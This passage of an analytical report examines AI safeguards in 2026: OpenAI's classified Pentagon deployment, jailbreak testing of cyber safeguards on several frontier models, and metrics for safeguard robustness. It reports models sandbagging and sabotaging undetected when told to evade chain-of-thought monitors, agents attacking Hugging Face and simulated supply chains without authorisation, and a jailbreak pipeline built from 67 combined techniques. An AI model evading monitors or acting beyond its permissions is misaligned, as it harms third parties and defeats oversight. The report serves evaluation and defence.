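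| Safety-trained models | No versions with the "guardrails off" | Training already part of OpenAI's products |
| Safety stack and classifiers | OpenAI runs and updates them | At least partly still to be built |
| Cleared staff | Engineers help users, with safety researchers "in the loop" | Promised for the deployment |

The evidence on the safety stack comes mainly from the tense OpenAI used to describe it. In his announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), Altman wrote, "We also will build technical safeguards". Nolan's first article likewise described technical systems that OpenAI "plans to build". The company's post of 28 February mentioned "a safety stack that we run", which could mean the filters it already used in other products. Those filters would still have needed new work, because a classifier trained to recognise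 questions about nerve agents has not learned to recognise domestic surveillance.

Under the distinctions from the hypothetical scam filter example, the contract terms existed, but the classifiers meant to enforce them were wholly or partly a promise.

### Why OpenAI might keep the promise

OpenAI has more control than a supplier that hands over a model with a list of rules. Because the model runs in the cloud, OpenAI can retrain a classifier or replace a faulty model, which would be much harder if copies were installed in aircraft. OpenAI said other laboratories had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. It was unwilling to do the same and kept full discretion over its safety stack.

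OpenAI had also stayed out of classified work for a time because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". Giving up that business showed some willingness to wait, but the post doesn't say what had changed by February or what test the safeguards had since passed. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", and OpenAI announced it within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so politics may have influenced the date as much as readiness did.

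OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms. To do so, the company would have to discover the breach and then confront a customer that had just banned a competitor over limits much like OpenAI's. Ending the contract would also remove OpenAI's staff and classifiers from the network, and it would not undo any surveillance already carried out.

### What a classifier can and cannot see

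By late November 2026, OpenAI had not published any test of the safeguards for its red lines. For biological weapons, it had reported refusal rates and described attacks on its safeguards by named outside testers such as UK AISI. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold real military requests but a weaker reason to withhold all results, since testers could invent realistic requests and OpenAI could publish how many the system blocked. Outside testers with security clearance might already have attacked the classified system, but they could not freely tell the public what they found.

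The surveillance rule would be hard to test even with care. Suppose an analyst gives the model call records for 400 people and asks which of them belong to the same group. This may be lawful intelligence work if the people are members of a foreign militia, but it may be the surveillance OpenAI has ruled out if they are American protesters. The records may contain only phone numbers and times, and the request can use the same words in both cases without stating the people's nationality or the legal authority for the search.

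The department could make users state a purpose and a legal authority with each request. That would give the classifier more information, but its accuracy would still depend on users telling the truth. Somebody could also spread a large surveillance project over thousands of requests, each summarising one person's records, so that only monitoring across many accounts would reveal it.

Blocking every doubtful request would not work either. Soldiers and analysts ask about weapons and tracking people as part of their jobs, so a strict filter would constantly block legitimate requests.

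OpenAI says that powering fully autonomous weapons would require deployment on edge devices, which the agreement excludes. Cloud-only deployment does keep the model out of a drone that has lost its data link, but a connected weapon could in principle still receive instructions from a model in a data centre. A model can also help choose targets without steering a weapon. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A human may approve each target a model identifies, but the model's logs would not show whether that person studied the evidence first.

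### Could OpenAI verify its own red lines?

OpenAI claims in its post that its architecture "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To verify this for surveillance, the company would need a complete log of requests and answers, including requests that other software sends automatically. It would also need to know whose data the user had supplied, how the department had obtained it and what legal authority covered the search. For weapons and high-stakes decisions, it would have to trace the model's answers after they were produced and find out who acted on them.

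OpenAI may be able to collect the log if the classified network lets its staff inspect the traffic. The department holds most of the rest. Cleared engineers could learn some of it by working beside the users, although their job is to make the system useful, not to audit it. OpenAI has not said publicly how much traffic its staff can read or what they must do if they see a violation. The public evidence suggests that its architecture could help detect some breaches, but does not support the claim that it can verify compliance with all three red lines.

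Anthropic's experience gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a developer may not know how the military has used its model. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic had supplied Claude through Palantir, so OpenAI may see more through its own cloud service.

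OpenAI would be checking the department's conduct "independently" in the sense that it wouldn't rely on the department's word, but it would also be judging its own safeguards under a contract that pays it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. In a report on the business of military AI, the Brennan Center similarly observes that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake.

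An outside check would have to come from people with clearance who answer to neither OpenAI nor the department, such as a congressional committee's technical staff. They could send a mix of permitted and forbidden test requests through the live system, compare the logs with the department's records, and publish the error rates without describing any mission. In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced an initiative to give oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. That could ease their shortage of technical knowledge, though they would be learning partly from a company they are meant to oversee.

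### What has emerged since March

*Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that on 1 May the department announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies to put AI on two categories of classified network. By September, The Intercept described tools based on the 2025 prototypes as deployed across the department's classified networks. Neither account includes evidence that OpenAI had finished or tested the promised classifiers.

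More is known about the unclassified version of ChatGPT. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that it was expected in early July. The Pentagon approved it on 31 August "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The delay suggests that someone was willing to hold the product back until it passed. But this system was separate from the classified one, and a security test can show that a system protects military data without showing that it would refuse to help with domestic surveillance.

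In July OpenAI published its National Security Principles. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), repeats the three restrictions and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It does not say whether the safety stack was complete or how well it worked.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of OpenAI's contract, among the papers published in September, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Such a clause would be in tension with Altman's assurance that the government would not override a refusal. It does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon wanted help with forbidden tasks, because a military user has good reason to want fewer mistaken refusals.

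OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the wording was not in the signed contract. The Pentagon also denied agreeing to the clause. Biddle had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation while the department investigated. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. The papers establish that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not that OpenAI agreed to it. The February 27 amendment may also have replaced whatever the two sides had accepted earlier.

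That amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including combatant commands, which supports one of the company's February promises. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which might show what OpenAI can inspect and who reviews its findings, but the government redacted the whole section before releasing the document.

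## April to November 2026: cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders can test publicly sold AI products far more easily than those on classified networks. In 2026 they had a new reason to test them, because the best models had become good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Security teams need the same ability to repair their own systems, so developers did not want to remove it. They planned to sell the models widely and rely on safeguards to keep the most dangerous uses from the public.

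### What the models could do

UK AISI measures this ability with 95 hacking exercises and several simulated computer networks. On the hardest exercises, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, succeeded 71.4% of the time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. One simulated attack on a company takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results apply to poorly protected organisations and don't show how either model would do against a well-defended one.

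Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos Preview, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, a contrast Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The scores alone don't support The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, because, according to OpenAI, UK AISI had access to a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cyber requests than the public one. Whether the public got less help than the institute's testers could, as intended, depended on the safeguards.

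Even an excellent safeguard on these models is useful only for a limited time. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on a closed model therefore mainly gives defenders time to fix their software, though even a few months would be valuable to a hospital with a backlog of security updates.

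### GPT-5.5 and the repair nobody outside could check

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful cyber requests and added the two-stage check it already used on other models. Because GPT-5.5 was more capable, the company also restricted large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and combining several flaws into one attack. Security professionals who proved their identity could get more help through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

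UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It obtained forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. An intruder usually needs help with a long series of steps, so a jailbreak that works only in a single reply is less useful.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration problem. According to The Decoder, the problem was in the deployed version, which would be more worrying because customers would have had it too. OpenAI's system card mentions it only in the version provided to UK AISI.

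OpenAI had some other evidence that the repairs worked. Outside red-teamers had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and the company reported that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This check is worthwhile because a repair can easily fail to stop even the attack that prompted it, but it covers only attacks OpenAI already knew about. The only public figure for how much effort it takes to find a new attack is UK AISI's six hours, which applied to the safeguards before the repairs. Giving the institute a working copy and a few more days might have produced a figure for the repaired safeguards.

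### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in stages. On 26 June it announced a preview for a small group of vetted partners, a limit the US government had requested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. In the announcement, OpenAI described several layers of safeguards, which it said it had pressure-tested for real-world attacks.

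The preview's system card supported that statement with OpenAI's own automated tests, but its section on safeguards had no results from outside red-teamers. There, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added the outside results on 9 July, when the model became broadly available. Four private red-teaming organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, so their work overlapped with the preview. This is a reasonable way to run a preview if the developer knows who the users are and is willing to delay the wider release if the testers find something serious.

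Sol also had a new kind of classifier, which examines the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) instead of text. If the pattern suggests harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one, and a good result on Sol doesn't guarantee a good result on its successor.

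Three groups tried to break the combined safeguards before the July release.

| Who attacked GPT-5.6 Sol | Effort or access | Result | Position at general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attackers | More than 700,000 hours of computing on one type of chip | Best universal jailbreak solved 10% of test tasks | 0% for the same jailbreak |
| Four private organisations | More than a month, with a view inside the safeguards | Findings not itemised | OpenAI says it mitigated all of them |
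| UK AISI | Several rounds, with a view inside the safeguards | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | OpenAI had worked on those reported, and UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

The automated campaign used as much computing as one such chip could do in about 80 years of continuous work. OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an attacker has to get the model through hundreds of actions without a safeguard stopping it. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for Sol without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak reduced the model's skill only slightly. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10%, and OpenAI's repairs reduced it to zero. OpenAI makes clear that the zero applies only to this attack.

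UK AISI's results are less reassuring because the institute kept inventing new attacks. OpenAI does not list the jailbreaks by round, but it states that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, including the later ones, which tested an improved system. Some of these jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. After the last round before launch, OpenAI "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported", but it does not say that it closed them all. The card contains no UK AISI result showing that the final version resisted a new attack.

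As in 2025, the testers had information that criminals would lack, this time including the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the rules, so an outsider would probably need much longer to find a jailbreak. But OpenAI did not publish the number of rounds or the hours each jailbreak took, so readers can't tell whether the later ones were harder to find. Increasing difficulty would have been the best evidence that the repairs were working.

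OpenAI argued that the remaining risk was acceptable partly because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the effort required grows quickly. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. At that rate, if an attack needed five dangerous steps and the monitor judged each independently, the attacker would get all five past it only about three times in 10,000.

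A universal jailbreak like the one UK AISI had found undermines that calculation, because a method that gets the first step past the safeguards will probably work on the second too. OpenAI would then have to rely more on detecting, investigating and banning suspicious accounts, perhaps after an attacker had already obtained useful help.

OpenAI also reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. That may reflect a real improvement, but a filter that is stricter with everybody would also block more. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience to legitimate users and let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. To judge whether the safeguards were ten times better, readers would need to know how many attacks they missed and how many harmless requests they stopped.

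The improvement did not extend to biology. OpenAI recorded a slight decline from GPT-5.5 in how safely the model itself handled biology prompts, although it also refused fewer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's description of the safeguards for this launch as its "most robust yet" could mislead a buyer mainly concerned about biology.

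### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, while outside teams were attacking Sol, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could buy Fable 5, so its safeguards were the barrier between ordinary customers and a model that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

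Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, and had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches only low-risk help. The company wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of 30 June. The post does not give the number of hours or attempts behind that claim, so it is hard to compare with UK AISI's results on OpenAI's models.

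After the model returned to sale, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should block.

| Type of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
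| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already can | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks are likely |

### The suspension

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of the release. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got it back the next day.

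Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous and had yielded only routine defensive work. It later published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks with its partners' help. The scale would rate a finding that adds nothing to existing tools as only informational.

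The order shows that officials thought the problem serious enough to act at once, and their caution is understandable. By 12 June a powerful model had been on sale for three days, and outsiders had already got past the barrier between its public and restricted versions. The first results of a bypass don't show everything an attacker could do with it. Finding out would take time, and meanwhile anyone could use the model.

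Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, although Anthropic says it spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic is a little generous in describing the results as routine defensive work. It lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, so the classifiers appear to have missed something they were meant to stop, even if smaller models could produce the same code.

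Anthropic has the stronger case on the practical danger, but most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales while the model was offline. In *GPT-5.6*, the outside commentator thezvi also wrote that the bypass probably wasn't a practical problem. He argued that defensive and offensive security involve much of the same work, so a model that can write secure code will inevitably know things that help attackers. The argument is sensible, but he did not present it as a test of Amazon's findings.

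According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the same government that had restricted the model, so its approval carries some weight. But Anthropic reported this opinion without CAISI's results, so readers don't know how long the researchers spent attacking either version or whether any attacks succeeded.

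### What the new classifier added

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says that when an attempt does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Like the 0% result for GPT-5.6 Sol, this figure covers only a known attack.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. The company did not say how many more. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

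When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could do the same work. Opus 4.8's own safeguards might still block the request, but if Anthropic is right that the danger is low, the new classifier prevented little harm and made the product worse for programmers. However, it gave the government a specific fix to cite, which may have helped end the suspension.

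Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were treated very differently. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks over what Anthropic described as a minor jailbreak. OpenAI put Sol on general sale eight days after Fable 5's return, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The difference may be because Fable 5's underlying model was more dangerous, or because the government had already asked OpenAI to limit Sol's preview. Even so, a company would struggle to tell from these cases what kind of test result would stop a release.

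### GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI justified wide access to Sol partly by arguing that the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks. Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. OpenAI warned that this advantage for defenders might shrink, and less than two months later it announced that its next model could carry out such an attack by itself.

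In tests led by experts, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on a user's computer if the user simply opened a file in the browser. During a separate benchmark, the model found and used two more unreported vulnerabilities. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the protections. At launch in September, OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

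OpenAI's published safeguard results show a large improvement in refusal training. Sol refused 59% of requests on the cyber jailbreak tests, while Astra refused 91.5% and failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, which could slow an attacker who needs many tries.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests that used jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and, this time, new rounds of attacks by its latest automated red-teaming systems. OpenAI built these systems itself, so they may miss the same weaknesses it does. The overview also mentions external jailbreak testing but does not report how long the testers spent or how often they succeeded.

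OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning became less reliable with Astra. The monitors check the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before it acts, for harmful plans. OpenAI found that Astra controls these notes better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI emphasises that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. It also extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools for outside users, though the monitors may now miss more harmful plans.

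### When the model itself attacks

Astra's safeguards also have to stop the model from attacking systems without permission, even when the user has no bad intentions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards as part of the test and believes they would have prevented the attack.

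That belief rests on tests OpenAI ran itself after the event, and no outside confirmation accompanied the announcement. It may well be correct, but developers often switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so protections that work for customers may be absent during the most dangerous experiments.

OpenAI then designed a test based on the incident, which gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark. Astra never did, and OpenAI presented this as evidence that Astra was much better at staying within what it was authorized to do.

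On 28 September UK AISI published a less favourable result from its own new test. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. Such attacks compromise software or a service that other people rely on, so one break-in can reach many victims.

Both results can be right because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI's test resembled an incident the company had already studied and worked to prevent, while UK AISI looked for another kind of misbehaviour. The institute's finding is a good reason not to treat a perfect score on one test as proof that the model will respect limits elsewhere. But the institute observed these attacks in simulations, so the finding doesn't show how often Astra would attempt one in the product customers use.

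Anthropic has had a similar problem with the model that underlies both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October, UK AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Mythos 5, but both depend on the model staying within its limits.

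### Lockdown Mode

In November a security firm reported a flaw in Lockdown Mode, a different kind of OpenAI safeguard. This optional ChatGPT setting is for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing and agents. An attacker who tricks the model through prompt injection should then have fewer ways to get private data out. The approach is sound in principle because it doesn't depend on a classifier recognising every malicious instruction.

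Check Point Research found that a weakness in how ChatGPT displayed certain content allowed an attacker to bypass those restrictions, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The researchers said an attacker could have extracted sensitive data and possibly stolen passwords or delivered malware. TechRadar claims in its headline that the flaw gave access to a user's entire chat history, but the article does not describe a demonstration of that or report that any criminals used the flaw.

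OpenAI blocked the workaround on its servers, so users did not have to install anything. This kind of flaw is usually easier to fix than a jailbreak, because engineers can close a specific route out of the application instead of training a model to recognise many variations of a request. But red-teaming only the model would not have found it. TechRadar does not report whether Check Point attacked the repaired version.

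## Measuring how hard a safeguard is to break

Developers and testers measure a safeguard's strength in four main ways: the share of harmful requests it blocks, the hours an expert needs to break it, the money an attacker would have to spend, and the severity of the jailbreaks people find. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place in a public comparison of safeguards, although UK AISI had broken its safeguards in every round of testing.

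### The share of harmful requests blocked

The simplest test is to send a model many harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Scale AI ranked models this way on its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025. The test used 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 such prompts. If its true failure rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the clean run puts the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean tries gives almost the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". A rate of 0.3% would still allow 3,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To show that the failure rate is no more than three in a million,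 a tester would need about a million clean tries.

Small chances also add up for a persistent attacker. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully advertise that this safeguard blocks 99% of attacks, but someone who spent an afternoon trying would probably still get past it.

Both calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing. Real attackers do learn, so 63% may be far too low. They also look for prompts unlike those in the test, and the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to such prompts.

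A model can be much less resistant to an attack that adapts to its replies than to fixed attacks. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of language models' safety and security, scored resistance to jailbreaks out of 100. Grok 4.1 scored 99 against a set of fixed attacks but 38 against an adaptive attack, and Gemini 3 scored 95 and 20. Fixed attacks can also hide progress. Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5 both scored above 99 against them, but the score against the adaptive attack rose from 41 for Claude 3.5 to 96 for Claude 4.5.

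Some testers now report results over several attempts. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. For prompt injection, it records how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rate as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, about one in 650 would succeed against Argon and one in six against Nemotron. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a single-attempt test would miss.

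A high block rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a model that refuses everything blocks every attack. Scale AI's *Fortress* therefore pairs each of its roughly 1,000 harmful prompts with a harmless counterpart, and scores each model separately on how often it answers the harmful prompts and how often it refuses the harmless ones. Comparing a model's behavior with and without an attack also helps. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attacks than in its ordinary safety test. A buyer who sees only the ordinary score will overestimate how well the model resists a deliberate attack.

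### Hours of expert work

Timing how long an expert takes to break a safeguard avoids the problem of fixed prompts, because the expert can keep changing the attack until it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the older system by finding and applying a publicly known attack. Getting such answers from the newer system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

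This is progress, although the institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But the comparison doesn't show that any one developer made its safeguards 40 times stronger in half a year, because the institute did not name the two systems and they may have come from different companies. It also found large differences between companies, even among recent releases.

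Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, gave some of those times in a talk that December, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A company can therefore truthfully quote five hours for a model whose safeguards on most other harmful subjects break in 10 minutes. Coverage can be patchy even within one subject. The institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak.

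The institute's later figures are for cyber misuse. Breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours, The Decoder reported, and breaking GPT-5.6 Sol's often took a matter of hours. The drop from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards got worse, because the tests covered different subjects and the attackers had been improving. Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a safeguard that takes six hours to break may be much stronger than one that took six hours a year earlier.

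Davies himself called time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure records how long one skilled team took to find one attack, and another team might have got lucky in the first hour or been stuck for a week. The figure also depends on how much the developer helped the team. Automation makes time harder to interpret, because a program that searches for jailbreaks overnight takes hardly any expert time but may use a lot of computing. The hours also don't apply to anyone who copies a published jailbreak.

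Buyers can't avoid these difficulties by choosing the most capable model. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In its view, safeguards are strong mainly where companies have put effort and money into building and testing them.

Resistance to prompts also does not protect a model that people can download. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, scored 99 against the adaptive attack in *aiXamine*, higher than any of the commercial models. But that score is for the unaltered model, and the institute points out that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove refusal training with basic techniques.

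### The price of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the research organisation that had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used the same pool of attacks on each model.

The researchers started with 67 basic techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so the team had to sample them. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

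The team then prepared 360 requests that no safeguard should allow, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers screened the attacks first. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The researchers tried the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

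| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The expert's choices made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, although the expert-built attacks had produced ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, however, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

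The counts depend on an automated grader, which the researchers checked against human judgements of 600 answers. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol look credible, because human reviewers confirmed no successful jailbreaks in a sample of 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

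A search that finds nothing has no average cost per jailbreak, so the $14,200 comes from a calculation much like the one for 1,000 clean tries. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to set an upper limit on how common working jailbreaks could be in their pool, worked out how many attacks someone would have to try before finding one, and multiplied that by the cost of each try. If a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least $14,200. It might cost much more, and a cleverer method might be cheaper.

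The dollar amounts are much less certain than the ranking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24. The technical report's appendix estimates $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply and then confirms the promising ones, and $954 for one who tests every attack thoroughly. These estimates include the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and they account for many successful attacks being near-copies of one another. The ranking stayed the same whenever the researchers varied their assumptions. FAR.AI also claims in its summary that an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, which conflicts with the technical report's finding on biology.

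Even if the true price is ten times higher, a few hundred dollars would not stop a serious attacker. Attackers can also choose which model to use, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get similar help from Grok, although Grok may be less capable.

### A floor, and why a model can pass it and still fail

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get dangerous instructions out of the model. FAR.AI calls this a floor because the attacks are widely accessible and other developers already use defences that stop them. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have provided, but one that passes may still be far from secure because the standard covers only common attacks.

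The standard leaves out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adapt to its replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running them on hundreds of requests would have been too expensive. The 500 expert-built attacks were also fixed in advance. The red-teamer had to divide them evenly among 23 core strategies and did not tailor them to any model. An expert attacking Sol directly would drop attacks that failed and develop the ones that nearly worked.

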